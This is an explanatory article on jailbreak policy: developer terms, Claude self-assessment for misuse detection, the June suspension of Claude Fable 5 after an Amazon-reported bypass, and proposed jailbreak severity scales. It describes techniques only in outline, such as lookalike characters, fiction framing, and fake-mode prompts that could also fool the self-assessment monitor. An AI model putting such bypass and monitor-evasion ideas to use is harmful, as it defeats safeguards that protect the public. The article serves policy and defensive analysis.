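### What AI companies forbid and how they check

AI developers' usage policies forbid jailbreaking, even for research. These policies bind a developer's customers, but someone who only reposts a prompt may never have agreed to them. Developers can enforce their terms against people who use jailbreaks, but they have to find those people first.

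Anthropic uses Claude to help search for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which software adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives its reason in one sentence. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

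On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues say that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. However, the percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they wouldn't fall if both missed the same jailbreak. Fake-mode prompts may be a particular problem for this method. If a prompt has led Claude to treat a conversation as an authorized test, that prompt is still there when Claude assesses the conversation.

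A company that confirms misuse can close the account, but that may not stop a determined person for long. Trim, who advertised a hacking tool built on Claude, had reportedly bought access from a grey-market reseller for $4. The prompt also stays in circulation after the account is closed.

Companies also have to decide how to treat users with good reasons for asking. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual uses, low-risk dual uses, and benign uses such as debugging. Penetration testing and red-teaming fall into the high-risk category, although professionals do both every day. A legitimate test differs from an attack in who is doing it and with whose permission, and a classifier can't determine either from the request. Anthropic therefore intends Fable 5's classifiers to block this work until it can better limit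 access to people it knows are legitimate.

### What the law covers

Breaking a company's terms isn't the same as breaking the law, but people who test chatbots can't always tell how much legal protection they have. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that safe-harbor promises may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from their ordinary security programmes.

Britain's Home Office was drafting a defense for security researchers under the Computer Misuse Act, the country's main law against hacking, according to the May issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security policy newsletter. Such a defense would help someone accused of accessing a computer without permission, but it is less clear how it would help someone who types a jailbreak into a chatbot they are allowed to use, or who posts the jailbreak for others.

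American lawmakers have also considered how far AI companies should be liable for harm their models help cause. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". After a public backlash, OpenAI walked back its support. The outcome of this debate could affect how quickly companies fix published jailbreaks, since a company that might have to pay for the damage has more reason to hurry.

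None of these measures settles whether a person may publish the text of a jailbreak. The US government's most forceful response to a jailbreak so far restricted access to the model, so it did not settle that question either.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos 5.

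Within two days, someone publicly claimed that Fable 5 had been jailbroken, but Anthropic disputed the claim. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a claim by Pliny the Liberator, whose reported tricks included lookalike characters and fictional stories.

The government acted over a different bypass, in which Amazon researchers used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised concerns with senior officials on 11 June. According to the Miami Herald (2026), Amazon engineers gave their report to the Commerce Department the next day.

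That same day, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a source familiar with the company who said Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

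Most of what is known about the government's reasoning comes from press reports. Nolan lists Jassy's warning, unauthorized Chinese access and fears about cyberattacks as reasons. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, the Amazon report showed a way to reach Mythos 5, which alarmed the White House because China might use it too.

Anthropic objected that the finding was minor. Its officials told the administration that the bypass was relatively simple and didn't show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could do the same things, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

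The argument that a bypass doesn't reveal a flaw makes more sense given how Anthropic sets its classifiers. They block dangerous and ambiguous requests, and also many that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore have reached only something in the margin, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal one unlocks a whole class. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as minor.

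Anthropic later published test results to support this. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed the Amazon report for Anthropic and saw the prompts as ordinary defensive work, told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the findings justified. Her view deserves some caution because Anthropic chose to show her the report, but she doesn't always side with AI companies. She has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Other cybersecurity researchers signed an open letter calling the suspension dangerous, according to SentiSense's *US Bans Fable 5 Release Due to Alleged National Security Concerns*.

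The government had a reasonable argument. If a few researchers can get past one part of a new model's safeguards within days, a well-funded attacker might get past more of them, and officials couldn't know on 12 June how much more. Export controls can't bring back what an attacker has already obtained, so waiting had risks. But this is a better argument for urgent testing than for cutting off every user, especially if older models could already do what the report described.

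On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If they did find the old safeguards that strong, the case for the suspension is weaker.

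The new classifier also wrongly flags more requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The fix ended the suspension, but judging by Anthropic's own evidence, it may have done little to reduce what an attacker could get from Claude.

A private report led to all of this. If every public jailbreak collection had disappeared on 11 June, Amazon would still have had its prompts, and the government would presumably still have acted on them. The order restricted who could use two models, and the public claims about Fable 5 drew only a rebuttal from Anthropic, so the episode was not a crackdown on publishing.

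Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share the resulting safeguards for independent testing, and join a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities set up under a presidential order of 2 June. It also opened a public channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the channel's openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic still requires secrecy from participants in its programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks, which are at least as dangerous.

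### How Anthropic's severity scale works

The dispute over the Amazon report was partly about how serious the bypass was, and there was no agreed measure of that. Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In early July, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below.

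A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
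| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is about hacking expertise, while ease of weaponization is about skill with language models. One jailbreak could take weeks of clever prompting but produce something that impresses an expert, while another could work at once but help only a beginner.

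If *C*, *B*, *W* and *D* are the four scores, in the order of the table, the rule is

initial level = 0 if *C* = 0, and otherwise the level assigned to the total *C* + *B* + *W* + *D*

The grader can then raise the level but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include an especially dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

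One of Anthropic's examples imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If this happened that month, when no other tool could find the flaw, the capability gain would be large, and the grader would go on to score the other axes and add up the scores. If the same jailbreak got the same answer from a model today, the attacker would gain nothing, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The grader would therefore set *C* = 0 and stop scoring, and the result would be CJS-0.

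Under the rule, even a famous jailbreak can rate zero. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes another example at that level, in which a model produces a harmless SQL injection (a standard attack on databases) like those in common tutorials. At the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4.

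Like that CJS-4 prompt, Dev Mode v2 was public and people could reuse it for anything. A modern equivalent that worked on a model like Fable 5 could be critical, but the original, used on a 2023 chatbot to write simple malware, would probably provide no capability gain today. The number of prompts in a collection is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is on this scale. The scale also covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't apply to the erotica that many people wanted from the old prompts.

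The Amazon finding would apparently also rate CJS-0, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report. Some people will be suspicious of a scale that gives its lowest rating to the bypass that led to the shutdown of its main author's best model. The principle is still sensible, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers already have isn't much of a reason to withdraw a model.

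### What the discoverability score rewards

Publishing a confidential jailbreak moves its discoverability score from zero to the maximum. Suppose a jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 3 for ease of weaponization. Its total is 8 if a trusted researcher reports it privately and 12 if the researcher posts it publicly, assuming the maximum for discoverability is 4, as it is for capability gain. Whether the higher total raises the jailbreak's level depends on the cut-offs.

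Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks, so a researcher who worries that a private report will sit in a queue could get faster attention by publishing. Coordinated disclosure is supposed to encourage the opposite. But a public jailbreak is more urgent, because more people can use it while the company works on a fix, and a scale that ignored this would be worse at setting priorities.

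The problem is mostly that a single number is used to decide both how quickly a company should act and how much credit or money a finder deserves. A company could use all four axes for the first decision and only the first three for the second. Anthropic's channel for Fable 5 jailbreaks doesn't pay, so nobody can earn more there by publishing first, but a bounty that paid by CJS level would make that possible.

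A developer that keeps its researchers quiet can report lower severity scores to the government, which gives companies another reason to use NDAs. A confidential jailbreak can also be dangerous even if its finder is trustworthy, because other people may find it independently. The draft partly allows for this by giving full marks to techniques that are very easy to find, but a grader has to guess how easy a technique is to find.

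The capability score depends on what attackers can already do, including with other AI models, so one company's lax safeguards could lower the severity rating of jailbreaks of everyone else's models. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* showed that two rival models were far easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. Counting a jailbroken rival as an existing tool might make a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 look minor, but not counting it may exaggerate what the attacker has gained.

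Other scoring systems avoid the discoverability problem by measuring different things. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is

score = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*)

where *BV* is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects and *BM* is the share of tested models. The other two terms appear to correspond to the remaining factors that 0DIN lists, which are flexibility across subjects and the dangerousness of the answers. If a jailbreak affected every company and model tested and scored 0.5 on both of the other terms, it would get 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 7. None of the listed factors is whether the technique is public, so posting it shouldn't change the score. But the formula gives 40% of the weight to how widely a jailbreak transfers, and a very dangerous jailbreak of a single model would lose most of those points.

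### Who should do the scoring

Resilient Cyber welcomes Anthropic's draft but argues that people in software security learned not to rely on severity scores alone. For years, the US government based its deadlines for fixing software flaws on CVSS scores, which don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. It now uses a method that considers such factors. Jailbreaks need similar context, because the same prompt is much more dangerous against an AI agent that controls a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot that can only talk.

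Ownership of the scale is another concern, because the companies drafting it also sell the models it will be used to rate. Resilient Cyber would prefer the work to move to an organization such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security standards and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's writer is a founding member of that scoring project and admits to being biased, but the companies also have a conflict of interest.

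Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to help extend it to other catastrophic risks. A published rubric at least lets outsiders dispute a grade. Where developers still grade reports themselves, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company would need its leaders' approval to overrule the expert and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

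By November, the work had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system with criteria including capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A shared system would make it harder for each company to choose a scale that makes it look good. But the Forum's members are AI companies, so an outside appeal would be just as useful under its system.
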